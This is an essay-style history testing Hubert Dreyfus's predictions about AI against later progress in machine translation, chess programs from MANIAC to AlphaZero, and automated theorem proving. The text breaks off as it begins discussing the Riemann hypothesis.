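In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. In its report, published in November 1966, the committee found no shortage of human translators. It also found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. Scientists could mostly work out what the unedited output meant, but it made "slow and painful reading". The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation.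 It recommended spending on tools for human translators and on basic research in computational linguistics, and most American funding for machine translation soon ended.

The ALPAC committee asked whether the government was getting value for money, which is a different question from Bar-Hillel's, although people often cite ALPAC as official confirmation of his argument. A plentiful supply of cheap translators is a good reason to stop paying for bad machines, whether or not good ones are possible. In Papert's terms, ALPAC found an economic barrier. The cuts also make the following years harder to interpret, because a field with little money will make slow progress even if its methods are sound.

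### A table of toy blocks

Bar-Hillel's colleagues had wanted to give the machine knowledge of the world. Terry Winograd made that task manageable by choosing a very small world for his doctoral work at MIT, which he finished around 1970. His program, SHRDLU, conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, which it could move with a simulated arm.

It did this very well. It carried out orders, answered questions about the scene and explained why it had made a move. A user could define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then tell the program to build one. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, the program correctly interpreted "it" as the taller block.

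SHRDLU also resolved some ambiguities of the kind that had defeated translation programs. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. Either a blue pyramid is on a block and should go into the box, or a block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. The program checked whether a blue pyramid was standing on a block, and if none was, it tried the second reading. It used facts about the world to interpret a sentence, as Bar-Hillel had said a translator must. It could do so because its world had only a handful of objects, and Winograd had given it a complete description of them.

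Researchers at MIT called such domains "microworlds". They hoped to make them gradually more realistic and then combine them until the result came close to understanding the real world, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*.

SHRDLU's handling of the verb "own" shows what went wrong. A user could tell the program that certain blocks were hers, and it would answer questions about which ones she owned. But Herbert Simon, who admired the program, pointed out in 1977 that it did this by attaching a label to the blocks. It did not represent what owning something involves, such as having paid for it, being able to show a receipt, or objecting when somebody else takes it. To add this, a programmer would have to include shops, money, promises and theft, each of which requires further concepts. Adding a second microworld about shops would not be enough, because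 someone would still have to work out how its facts bear on blocks. The number of possible connections grows quickly, since ten microworlds form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

The Dreyfus brothers went further, arguing that business and the theatre are elaborations of everyday life, not separate pieces that can be combined to make it up. They held that a person who understands the theatre already understands everyday life. A microworld leaves out this shared background, so in their view there was "no way" to extend microworlds until they reached it.

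The outcome supports the weaker claim that nobody managed it. But Winograd came to agree with the critics. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he "lost faith" in AI and taught Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. He later complained that the pressure to give demonstrations had led AI researchers to build Potemkin villages, which looked good from the front but had too little behind them.

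### Writing common sense down

Douglas Lenat took the opposite approach to the same problem. He reasoned that if programs fail because they lack common knowledge, somebody should write it all down. He started the Cyc project (from "encyclopedia") in 1984 at a research consortium of American computer companies in Austin, Texas. Cyc was to contain the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people who die stay dead and that nobody can be in two places at once.

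Lenat's staff entered the items by hand in a formal language based on logic, so that a program could draw conclusions from them. They soon found that common knowledge contains contradictions. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. They dealt with this by dividing the facts into contexts, so that a statement could be true in one and false in another.

Lenat expected Cyc to contain enough knowledge within ten years, by the mid-1990s, to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times the estimate (though the two counts may not cover quite the same things), and had taken more than a thousand person-years. It still could not learn by reading in the way Lenat had promised. His company, Cycorp, found customers for it in medicine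 and government, usually for specialised tasks, and he worked on it until he died in 2023.

Dreyfus discussed Cyc at length in the 1992 edition of his book, using one of Lenat's own examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window, and she wanted it." Lenat thought a program needs facts about dogs, windows and desires to see that "it" is the dog. Dreyfus suggested changing the ending to "she pressed her nose up against it", which makes "it" the window. He thought readers see this because they have bodies and know what it is like to stand in front of a shop, not because they consult a list of facts about noses and glass.

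This plausibly describes readers, but it doesn't show that a machine must do the same. A program could get both sentences right if it had learned, from enough text, that people press their noses against windows.

To Dreyfus, these projects were examples of the first-step fallacy. In each, a program did well where it needed little knowledge, and its makers took this as a start on the cases that need a lot. The charge fits the mechanical dictionary and the microworlds well, but it fits Cyc less well because Lenat went straight to the hard part. If he made a mistake, it was to think that the hard part consisted of a finite number of statements that people could write down in a reasonable time.

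### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed in 1958 that programs should reason about everyday matters from facts stated in logic. In April 1986, his *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986) answered an earlier text in which the Dreyfus brothers made much the same case as in their 1988 article. He accepted their history as roughly correct but complained that it left out his own programme. He said the programme had looked difficult to him from the start, so he had "always considered it likely" that AI would be a hard scientific problem.

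McCarthy agreed that the problem of common-sense knowledge was still unsolved, but he said this didn't prove it unsolvable. "It's just a fact that science takes a long time", he wrote. His example was everyday reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, and takes it back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this. Researchers had known about the general problem since the 1950s, but formal systems for this kind of reasoning appeared only in the late 1970s.

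He is surely right that an unsolved problem may be solvable. He may have expected the difficulty, as he claims, but some of the most prominent people in the field did not. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Marvin Minsky's prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. They say Minsky had hoped it would be a matter of cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts. Five years later he told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

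As an alternative, the brothers had suggested that a child playing with water and sand learns typical cases and typical responses to them, along with an ability to see when a new case is similar, rather than a theory of liquids and solids. McCarthy also objected that they never described this ability. His objection was fair in 1986, but the systems that eventually learned to translate do rely on something like it.

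### Learning from translations

Statistical translation, which a group at IBM developed from the late 1980s, learns from a large body of text that people have already translated, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. Nobody tells the program which words match. Suppose it has only two phrase pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. At first it gives each of the three French words a one-in-three chance of matching "the". But *la* appears both times that "the" does, while the others appear once each, so when the program recounts, the chance for *la* rises to 1/2, and on the next recount to 3/5. As *la* becomes a more likely match for "the", *maison* becomes a more likely match for "house", its chance rising from 1/3 to 1/2 and then to 4/7. Over millions of sentences, the program builds up a table of likely matches. It also uses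 English text alone to estimate how probable any string of English words is. To translate a French sentence F, it looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of P(E) × P(F | E), which favours sentences that are both good English and a good match for the French.

Neural translation largely replaced this method from about 2016. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The network turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers, then changes each list according to the other words, so that "pen" in a sentence about toys ends up with different numbers from "pen" in a sentence about ink. It produces the translation one word at a time, giving a probability to every word that might come next. During training, it incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word the human translator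 used. The penalty is about 2.3 if p was 0.1, and about 0.1 if p was 0.9. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, changes all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this for millions of sentences. A network whose weights reflect which things are usually found inside which others will choose the right word more often, so training pushes the weights in that direction without anyone entering the sizes of boxes and pens.

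General-purpose language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text rather than translations, have since overtaken the specialised systems. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task.

Bar-Hillel's sentence is no longer a good test, because people have quoted it for over sixty years and any large model's training data probably includes it. Around 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a new version of the problem. In one example, a program is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must identify what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program can't get both right by relying on which words usually appear together. By 2019 the best language models correctly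 answered about 90% of a standard set of 273 such questions, where guessing would get half. This is strong evidence against the view that no imaginable program could use relative sizes to interpret a pronoun or a noun, though it doesn't prove that the models reason about space as people do, and they did worse on harder sets of questions.

### How well machines translate now

The main comparison of translation systems is the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Judges score human reference translations alongside the machines' work, without assuming they are correct. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the contests in which judges had classified every error in detail. In 2022 and 2023 the human translation came first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 it came first in none of three.

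The 2025 contest used harder texts. The organisers picked recent documents, which the systems were unlikely to have seen, and used a program to select the most difficult news, speech and social media (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They compared 60 systems. For half of the 30 language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors and scored the translations. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of those 15 pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14.

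Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate and fiction was the easiest, the reverse of what Bar-Hillel expected in 1954. But this is weak evidence about great novels, because the English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers did not select the fiction for difficulty.

Machine translation looks weaker in the 2026 results. WMT (2026) planned to have people judge all the systems instead of letting automatic scores eliminate the weak ones. Those scores can mislead. In 2025 one system came first in nearly all the automatic rankings, but human judges placed it well below the best. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the results from the published data, which cover 48 systems and 102,060 judgements. Human translations made from scratch came first. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth, behind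 six of the competing systems, when every passage counted equally, but second when every document did. The judges didn't score every system on the same passages, so the ranking is only approximate.

In 2026 machines had trouble translating material whose meaning was partly outside the text, a problem similar to the one Bar-Hillel had described. Many documents came with a video or a screenshot, and the judges checked the translation against that as well as the transcript. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 out of 100 on text-only documents but 74.7 on the others. Human translators working from scratch scored about 83 on speech and about 84 on everything else. These figures come from different sets of documents, and errors in the automatic transcripts caused some of the machines' trouble.

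How good the machines look also depends on how carefully people check. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave 13 professional linguists unlimited time to check English-Russian translations from the 2024 contest. The linguists typically spent over six minutes on each passage from each system, compared with 34 seconds for the contest's own annotators, and found about seven times as many errors. Two of the seven machine systems, which were the best of their year, beat the human translator when errors were counted and weighted by seriousness. But the human narrowly came first when the linguists gave overall marks for accuracy and fluency. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may already be more accurate than people while writing less naturally.

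Other failures are more basic. Kocmi and colleagues report that the best systems still have trouble with non-standard spelling and slang, specialised terms, and grammatical gender in some languages. On 5,000 samples of everyday material, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, found at least one inaccuracy in 56% of the translations by its previous model, and something missing or added in 21%. The new model cut the second figure by about three quarters. (Other language models did the checking, so these numbers are rough. But people are not very consistent either: when ten professional annotators scored the same translation out of 100, their scores typically differed by about 16 points.)

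Machine translation is worst for languages with little text online. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate English documents into Kazakh and used automatic scores to pick the best version of each. Of the 198 translations picked, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. The scoring programs had rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh.

### Whether Dreyfus or his critics were right

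Dreyfus was right about the method. Companies kept improving rule-based translators for decades, and some were useful for getting the gist of a document, but nobody made one as good as a human translator by adding words and rules. The systems that did reach that level don't contain a better version of the 1954 dictionary, and they weren't developed from SHRDLU or Cyc.

Dreyfus's critics were right about the machine, since the new translators run on digital computers, which he had thought unable to handle ordinary language. Bar-Hillel's forecast was also wrong. Bar-Hillel (1962) said it seemed "quite certain" to a growing minority, himself included, that machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. It has done so, at least between widely used languages. He judged much better in the same article when he said the field was unlikely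 to get out of its impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach".

By 1988 Dreyfus had moved to a position that fits the outcome better. He and his brother argued that the attempt to write down common sense had failed and that neural networks, which most researchers had abandoned around 1970, were worth trying again. McCarthy was right that an unsolved problem may still be solvable, but the solution for translation did not come from the logic he had placed his hopes in.

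Researchers could learn little from the stalled projects about which new route to choose. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the report to which he attached his argument about the pen, also has a section against "the Overestimation of Statistics". Weaver had already suggested in 1949 that translation might be like breaking a code, and the IBM group later took up that idea. So Bar-Hillel criticised both the route that failed and an early form of the one that worked. His argument about the pen applied equally to both, since a table of word frequencies in 1960 contained no more information about the size of a playpen than a dictionary did. The statistical route worked later because researchers had millions of translated sentences in electronic form and computers fast enough to learn from them, neither of which existed in 1960.

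## Chess: from the losing programs of 1960 to Deep Blue

Chess programs don't face the difficulty that stopped the translation programs. The rules are exact and nearly everything that matters for the next move is visible on the board, so a program doesn't need facts about toy boxes or playpens. Dreyfus accepted this in 1965 but still doubted that digital computers would get much further at chess. Chess gives the clearest test of his forecast because games have winners and losers.

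### A small board and a ten-year-old

In 1956 a group at Los Alamos programmed MANIAC, a half-ton computer, to play chess on a six-by-six board without bishops. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023) describes the method. The program looked two moves ahead for each side and scored the resulting positions only by each player's remaining pieces and number of legal moves, with a pawn worth eight legal moves. The small board roughly halved the choices at each of the four turns, which cut the work by a factor of about 16 (2⁴), but the program still took about ten minutes per move.

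MANIAC played clumsily against itself. It then lost to Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and skilled player, giving up its queen after deliberating for twenty minutes. In its third game it beat a colleague who had just taken a week's crash course in chess. Paul Stein and Stanislaw Ulam wrote up the games in 1957 and judged that master-level chess was at least twenty years away. That same year Simon predicted that a computer would win the world championship within ten years. In 1981 Cray Blitz became the first computer to earn a master's rating, so Stein and Ulam's forecast was much more accurate than Simon's.

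In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program that used heuristics to choose which moves to examine. They said they had not fully debugged it. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

Dreyfus emphasized this game and what people were saying about chess machines in the meantime. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, for instance, had told a meeting of philosophers that the machines could find the textbook replies to a master's moves into the middle game. Papert found that Wiener admitted in the next sentence that when the machines go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Dreyfus also accused Simon of announcing a brilliant endgame program in 1962 while keeping quiet about the defeats. According to Papert, the "program" was a set of rules that people followed to find forced checkmates, and Simon's article was not about computers. Dreyfus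 was right that the machines played badly, but he was unfair to Simon.

### Dreyfus against Mac Hack

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could yet play "even amateur chess". Within two years Richard Greenblatt of MIT had written one that could. His program, Mac Hack, played in tournaments against people and earned provisional American ratings of 1338 and then 1493 in 1967, roughly the level of a modest club player. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. An AI newsletter printed the moves, with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

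Dreyfus later called himself a rank amateur at chess. The coach who annotated the game in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) thinks he was a beginner, so Mac Hack's tournament results are better evidence of its strength than this game.

Papert admits that he brings up the game partly to score a debating point, but he also uses the program to make a serious argument. Dreyfus had written that "significant developments" in chess and other hard areas would require a different kind of computer. Papert asks whether Mac Hack was significant. If it was, Dreyfus's forecast had already failed. If it wasn't, because it had not won the world championship, then the limit Dreyfus claimed for existing computers lay beyond what most people can do, and he had no reason to call researchers deluded for hoping to reach ordinary human competence.

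Papert also thinks the earlier defeats showed very little about computers. Those programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. Greenblatt had good debugging tools, and he designed Mac Hack to be easy for its programmers to understand and change. It may have been the first chess program with few enough bugs for anyone to see how well its method worked.

### What Dreyfus had claimed

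By 1997 *Newsweek* was reporting that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, trace this story to his sentence about the game of 1960, which described one past event. They also point out that chess, with its explicit data and rules, met his condition for a problem that a digital computer could solve in principle. But he listed chess among the "uncomputable games", by which he meant uncomputable in practice. Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as an argument by elimination:

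1. If chess is computable in practice, a computer must either trace every possible line of play to the end or use a shortcut that makes this unnecessary.
2. It can't trace every line.
3. There is no such shortcut.
4. So chess is not computable in practice.

The second premise is well supported. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, and that a computer taking a million steps a second would need 10⁹⁰ years to go through them.

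Nim shows what a shortcut would be like. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows have 3, 4 and 5 matches. In binary these are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column contains an odd number of ones. Taking two matches from the first row leaves 001, 100 and 101, in which every column has an even number of ones. The opponent has to change one row, which makes at least one column odd. The first player can then make every column even again, and by repeating this takes the last match. Nimrod, a computer on show at the 1951 Festival of Britain, played by this rule without looking ahead.

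Dreyfus gave no general proof that chess lacks a shortcut. Papert remarked that mathematicians didn't know of a practical method for playing perfect chess, just as they didn't know then whether Fermat's last theorem was true.

Dreyfus did argue against another option, using heuristics to discard unpromising moves. Martin and Williams explain that such rules hold only "other things being equal", and that he thought experts know when to break them but can't turn this knowledge into further rules. He also thought the definition of danger was circular, because whether a knight is in danger depends partly on whether the piece defending it is in danger, and so on. If a programmer kept refining the definition, Dreyfus thought, the program would end up in a loop, and heuristic chess would then be limited in principle.

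Papert replies that programmers routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of 4 is 4 times the factorial of 3, which is 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which is defined as 1, so the calculation stops there. A series of captures also has to end, because each capture removes a piece from the board.

The larger gap is in the first premise. A program doesn't have to play perfectly to beat a person, so it needs neither the whole tree nor a shortcut. It can look some distance ahead, score the positions it reaches and choose a move based on the scores. Dreyfus knew this, since he described the best checkers program as working this way. He thought this method would fail in chess because the number of possibilities grows too fast, so his argument depends on how fast they grow and how far ahead a program has to look.

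### The cost of looking ahead

A chess program chooses its move by the minimax method. It scores the positions at the end of every line it examines, then works backwards to find the best move now, on the assumption that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move (one player's turn) further multiplies the work by about 35. Looking six half-moves ahead requires scoring 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions.

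Most of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins its queen. It can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the first move. This technique is called alpha-beta pruning, and unlike a heuristic, it never discards a line that could change the program's choice. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes the combination of minimax and alpha-beta pruning as the best approach to chess programming. If the program tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only one reply at every second turn. Searching six half-moves ahead then requires examining 2 × 35³ − 1, or 85,749, final positions, and each further half-move multiplies the work by about 6, the square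 root of 35.

If computers double in speed every two years, a 35-fold increase takes about ten years and a 6-fold increase about five. The computation needed grows exponentially with depth, but computer speed also grows exponentially over time, so programs gain depth at a steady rate. They gain about six half-moves in thirty years, while the best human players improve much more slowly. The exponential growth in computation looked like a barrier to people who assumed computer speed was fixed.

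By the same arithmetic, cutting the time to search the whole tree from 10⁹⁰ years to one year would take about 299 doublings in speed, or six centuries. Dreyfus was right that nobody would search it all, but a program didn't have to do so to play chess well.

Chess programs hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, and some researchers concluded that the usual approach could not be improved much further. Most programs of the time examined only moves that looked plausible. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University stopped trying to choose plausible moves and had their program, Chess 4.0, examine every legal one. Programs of this kind kept improving as computers got faster.

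### Deep Blue

In 1988, Carnegie Mellon University's Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. It examined about 700,000 positions a second. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat it easily the next year. His rating was about 350 points higher, and his study of its earlier games may have been worth another 200. Judging by earlier machines, searching three half-moves deeper would close this 550-point gap. Each additional half-move required six times the speed, so the machine would have to be 216 (6³) times faster, examining about 150 million positions a second.

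Part of the team moved to IBM to build Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the 1996 version examined 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4–2. The 1997 version, which had 480 special chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, beat him 3½–2½.

In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions, enough to look about twelve half-moves ahead along every line and further along forcing ones. By the formula above, ideal pruning would need about 5 billion positions to reach that depth. Without alpha-beta pruning, the same machine would have needed about 1,700 years per move.

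Speed was only part of the explanation. After the 1996 defeat, the team decided the search was good enough and spent most of their time on how the machine scored positions. They increased the number of features it could recognise, such as king safety and pawn structure, from about 6,400 to over 8,000. They chose some of the new features after seeing what had gone wrong against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

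Martin and Williams emphasise a different part of Deep Blue, its database of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had occurred in those games, Deep Blue checked which moves had been played, how often, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. It gave a bonus to moves with a good record, and sometimes played one without searching. Martin and Williams say Dreyfus's argument left out this option. The machine could draw on experts' know-how without anyone turning it into rules, because the games recorded the experts' moves rather than their explanations.

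This is a real gap in the argument, but it is probably not why Kasparov lost. The store helped only in the opening, since later positions are nearly always new. Campbell and colleagues list it last among five factors in their success, and the first three are about search. Search mattered most, and it was the option Dreyfus had described in checkers.

Kasparov resigned the second game of the match in a position he could have drawn. His adviser Frederic Friedel said Kasparov had assumed that a machine playing so well must have calculated everything. Deep Blue's one-point margin over six games was too small to show which player was stronger. But in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2, and since then no one has seriously doubted that the best programs are stronger than the best human players.

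Experts had trouble judging how soon computers would challenge the best human players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling his AI students after the 1996 match that it would take many more years, but it took fifteen months.

### The argument on television

On 12 May 1997, the day after the match ended, The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer hosted Dreyfus and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dreyfus said the result had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the everyday world, because chess is completely isolated from the rest of human life. Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts, and said that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus read his sentence from 1965 aloud and complained that he had put up with this story for 35 years. He insisted that he had always said computers could in principle play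 world-champion chess.

Dennett was wrong about what Dreyfus had written. But Dreyfus also claimed on the programme that "everybody knew that eventually computers would win at chess", and nothing in his 1965 report suggests this. There he describes scoring chess positions as a method borrowed from human players, and calls such borrowing "doomed to failure" on a digital computer. Deep Blue later scored positions on 8,000 features. In his 1972 book Dreyfus still cited the failure to produce a chess champion as evidence of trouble for heuristic programs, though he said that how far they could go was an empirical question.

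Dennett thought that people speak of intuition when they don't know how something is done. If nobody knew how Deep Blue worked, he said, we would be very impressed with its intuitive powers. Friedel added that Kasparov had felt that the machine was forming plans and trying to trick him, and that Kasparov cared only about how it performed. Dreyfus was willing to judge machines by their performance, but he wanted to see them perform in the everyday world.

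Dreyfus and Dennett agreed about more than their tone suggested. Dennett called chess programming an offshoot from the most interesting work in AI, largely for Dreyfus's reasons, and said that real intelligence needed a body. Dennett, who was then working on the robot Cog, challenged Dreyfus to name something it would never do. Dreyfus answered that it would never understand natural language if its makers programmed it with symbolic rules. But he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons couldn't be intelligent. Digital computers can run such simulations, so by 1997 he was no longer defending his old claim about digital computers in general.

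### Programs that learned to judge positions

People chose the features that Deep Blue looked for. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and played 44 million games against itself. Its neural network takes in the whole board, estimates who will win, and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search then looks mainly at the moves with high probabilities. Training adjusts the network to predict the results of the games and the moves that the search ranks highest, which makes the next search better.

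In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. DeepMind published the results in 2018.

In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers removed the search. They trained a network on positions from 10 million games, using Stockfish's estimates of how good each move was. The network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without working through any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

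Dreyfus had said that a player "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board before counting out moves. AlphaZero works in a similar way, in that a network picks out a few moves and a search checks them. The 2024 network picks out moves and does almost nothing else.

This network learned its judgement from Stockfish, which calculates millions of moves. If that makes its apparent insight only stored calculation, the same could be said of a grandmaster's intuition, which comes from thousands of hours of play, much of it spent calculating. Martin and Williams describe Deep Blue as a machine drawing on human know-how, but that description doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned without human games or another program's evaluations.

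Nothing about these programs suggests that they experience part of the board as interesting, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine would need such an experience, as Bernard Williams argued in The New York Review of Books. Dreyfus's argument required that no digital computer could do what zeroing in does for a human player, and these networks do it very well.

Dreyfus quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" rather than sequences of operations on numbers. Both men thought this might require a new type of machine, but a new type of program was enough, and the computer running it still does arithmetic.

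### Two readings of the result

Chess seems to refute Dreyfus's forecast, and it also counts against the discontinuity thesis, at least for this one game. MANIAC and Deep Blue used the same basic procedure of looking ahead, scoring positions and working back. MANIAC looked four half-moves ahead and Deep Blue about twelve. At five years per half-move, the extra eight should have taken about forty years, and they took forty-one. The close match is partly luck, since MANIAC played on a smaller board and Deep Blue had special chips. A defender of Dreyfus can correctly say that programs imitating how players select moves did stall, and that later programs got past the stall by examining every move. But Dreyfus had predicted that digital computers would stall whichever method they used.

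On the other reading, chess needed less intelligence than people had assumed. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Kasparov said in 1989 that a machine able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays, according to Hoekenga's 2007 thesis *Mind over Machine* (not the Dreyfus brothers' book of the same title). Deep Blue could not write a play, or even play checkers. Its designers had reached the top level of chess by a method that led to nothing else, which is what the tree objection warns about.

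People can say this about any task once a machine has mastered it, so it matters whether they said it beforehand. Dreyfus partly did in 1965, when he wrote that chess does not depend on anything outside the game and put ordinary language in a separate area for that reason. But he had also used chess as his main example of fringe consciousness, and said chess programs failed because they lacked it. If good chess requires fringe consciousness, Deep Blue had it. If it doesn't, his description of how people play was no reason to doubt that programs could play well.

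Both readings can be correct, because a forecast about chess can fail even if chess is a poor guide to everything else. Dreyfus's practical advice that a player and a computer should work together was sound for a time. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner can rarely improve on their moves.

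## Mathematical proof: from the Logic Theorist to the results of 2026

Dreyfus divided theorem proving between two of his areas. He thought computers would do well in fields where a mechanical procedure can settle every question, and would struggle in the rest as they did with chess. The Logic Theorist, the best-known early success, worked in a field with such a procedure, but in 2026 AI solved famous problems in fields without one.

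### The Logic Theorist and a faster rival

Newell, Shaw and Simon tested the Logic Theorist on *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. They gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter, and it proved 38 of them. It failed on most of the others because it ran out of time or memory.

The theorems concern only words such as "or", "not" and "implies". One is that if a statement p implies its own negation, then p is false. The Logic Theorist could prove this from the axiom "p or p implies p". It replaced p with "not-p", which gives "not-p or not-p implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem. When no substitution worked, the program looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies the target" and tried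 to prove A instead.

One of the Logic Theorist's proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon wrote to tell Russell, who was delighted, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined to publish a note on the proof with the program as a co-author.

In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that, as Dreyfus reports, proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Wang had a faster computer, but also a better method. To test a theorem of this kind, one can assume it is false and see whether that leads to a contradiction. For "if p implies not-p, then not-p" to be false, p has to be true while "p implies not-p" is also true. But then not-p is true, which is impossible, so the theorem holds. This method always gives an answer because a formula has a limited number of combinations of true and false to rule out. A formula with three letters, for example, has only eight.

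Wang compared the Logic Theorist to a butcher's knife that had failed to kill a chicken. This was a little unfair, since Newell and Simon knew that such methods existed and wanted to study how people find proofs without them. But the comparison does show how little we can conclude about the value of heuristics from the program's 38 proofs.

Wang's program was also a much better example of Dreyfus's tree than the Logic Theorist was. It was fast and never failed in its own area, but no improvement could have extended it to the rest of mathematics. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church had proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in the fuller logic that most mathematics needs.

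### Gelernter's triangle and Fermat's last theorem

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which ran at IBM in 1959, worked backwards from the theorem as the Logic Theorist did. To prove two lines equal, for example, it looked for two congruent triangles that contained them. It also had a diagram, stored as coordinates, and dropped any intermediate goal that was false in it. A student does much the same when she sees that two triangles are different and doesn't try to prove them congruent.

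People admired the program most for a proof it had not discovered, which Dreyfus traced to Pappus. The proof compares a triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. This comparison takes no imagination for a program that handles strings of letters, because ABC and ACB are two different strings. People thought it showed originality because a person looking at the page sees one triangle and may not think of comparing it with itself.

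In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving "interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". No machine had done so by 1963. Dreyfus called this the first prediction with a short enough deadline to have already failed completely, and he was right to emphasize the failure. The part of Gelernter's program that worked best used a diagram to rule out bad goals, so it was no help in number theory, which has no such diagram.

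Paul Armer mentioned a sceptic who would not grant that machines think until one proved Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. No human had met that standard at the time either. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, with help from Richard Taylor on the last step. No machine can now meet the demand as the sceptic intended, because any large language model has been trained on text about Wiles's proof. The fair substitute is an unsolved problem of similar difficulty.

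The first respectable candidate for the theorem in Simon's second prediction came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP settled a question in algebra that Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s. EQP searched for eight days and found a proof that human mathematicians had not found. Simon's prediction came true 29 years late if the Robbins problem counts as important, and only in 2026 if it doesn't.

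### The Riemann hypothesis

By the autumn of 2026, AI was producing new mathematics in bulk. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, in May, then released ten more results in August and hundreds of papers in October. About half of all new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI.

The most famous result is about prime numbers, which thin out in a roughly predictable way. Near a number t, about one number in ln t is prime, so near a million it is about one in 14. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. Bernhard Riemann connected such errors to the function

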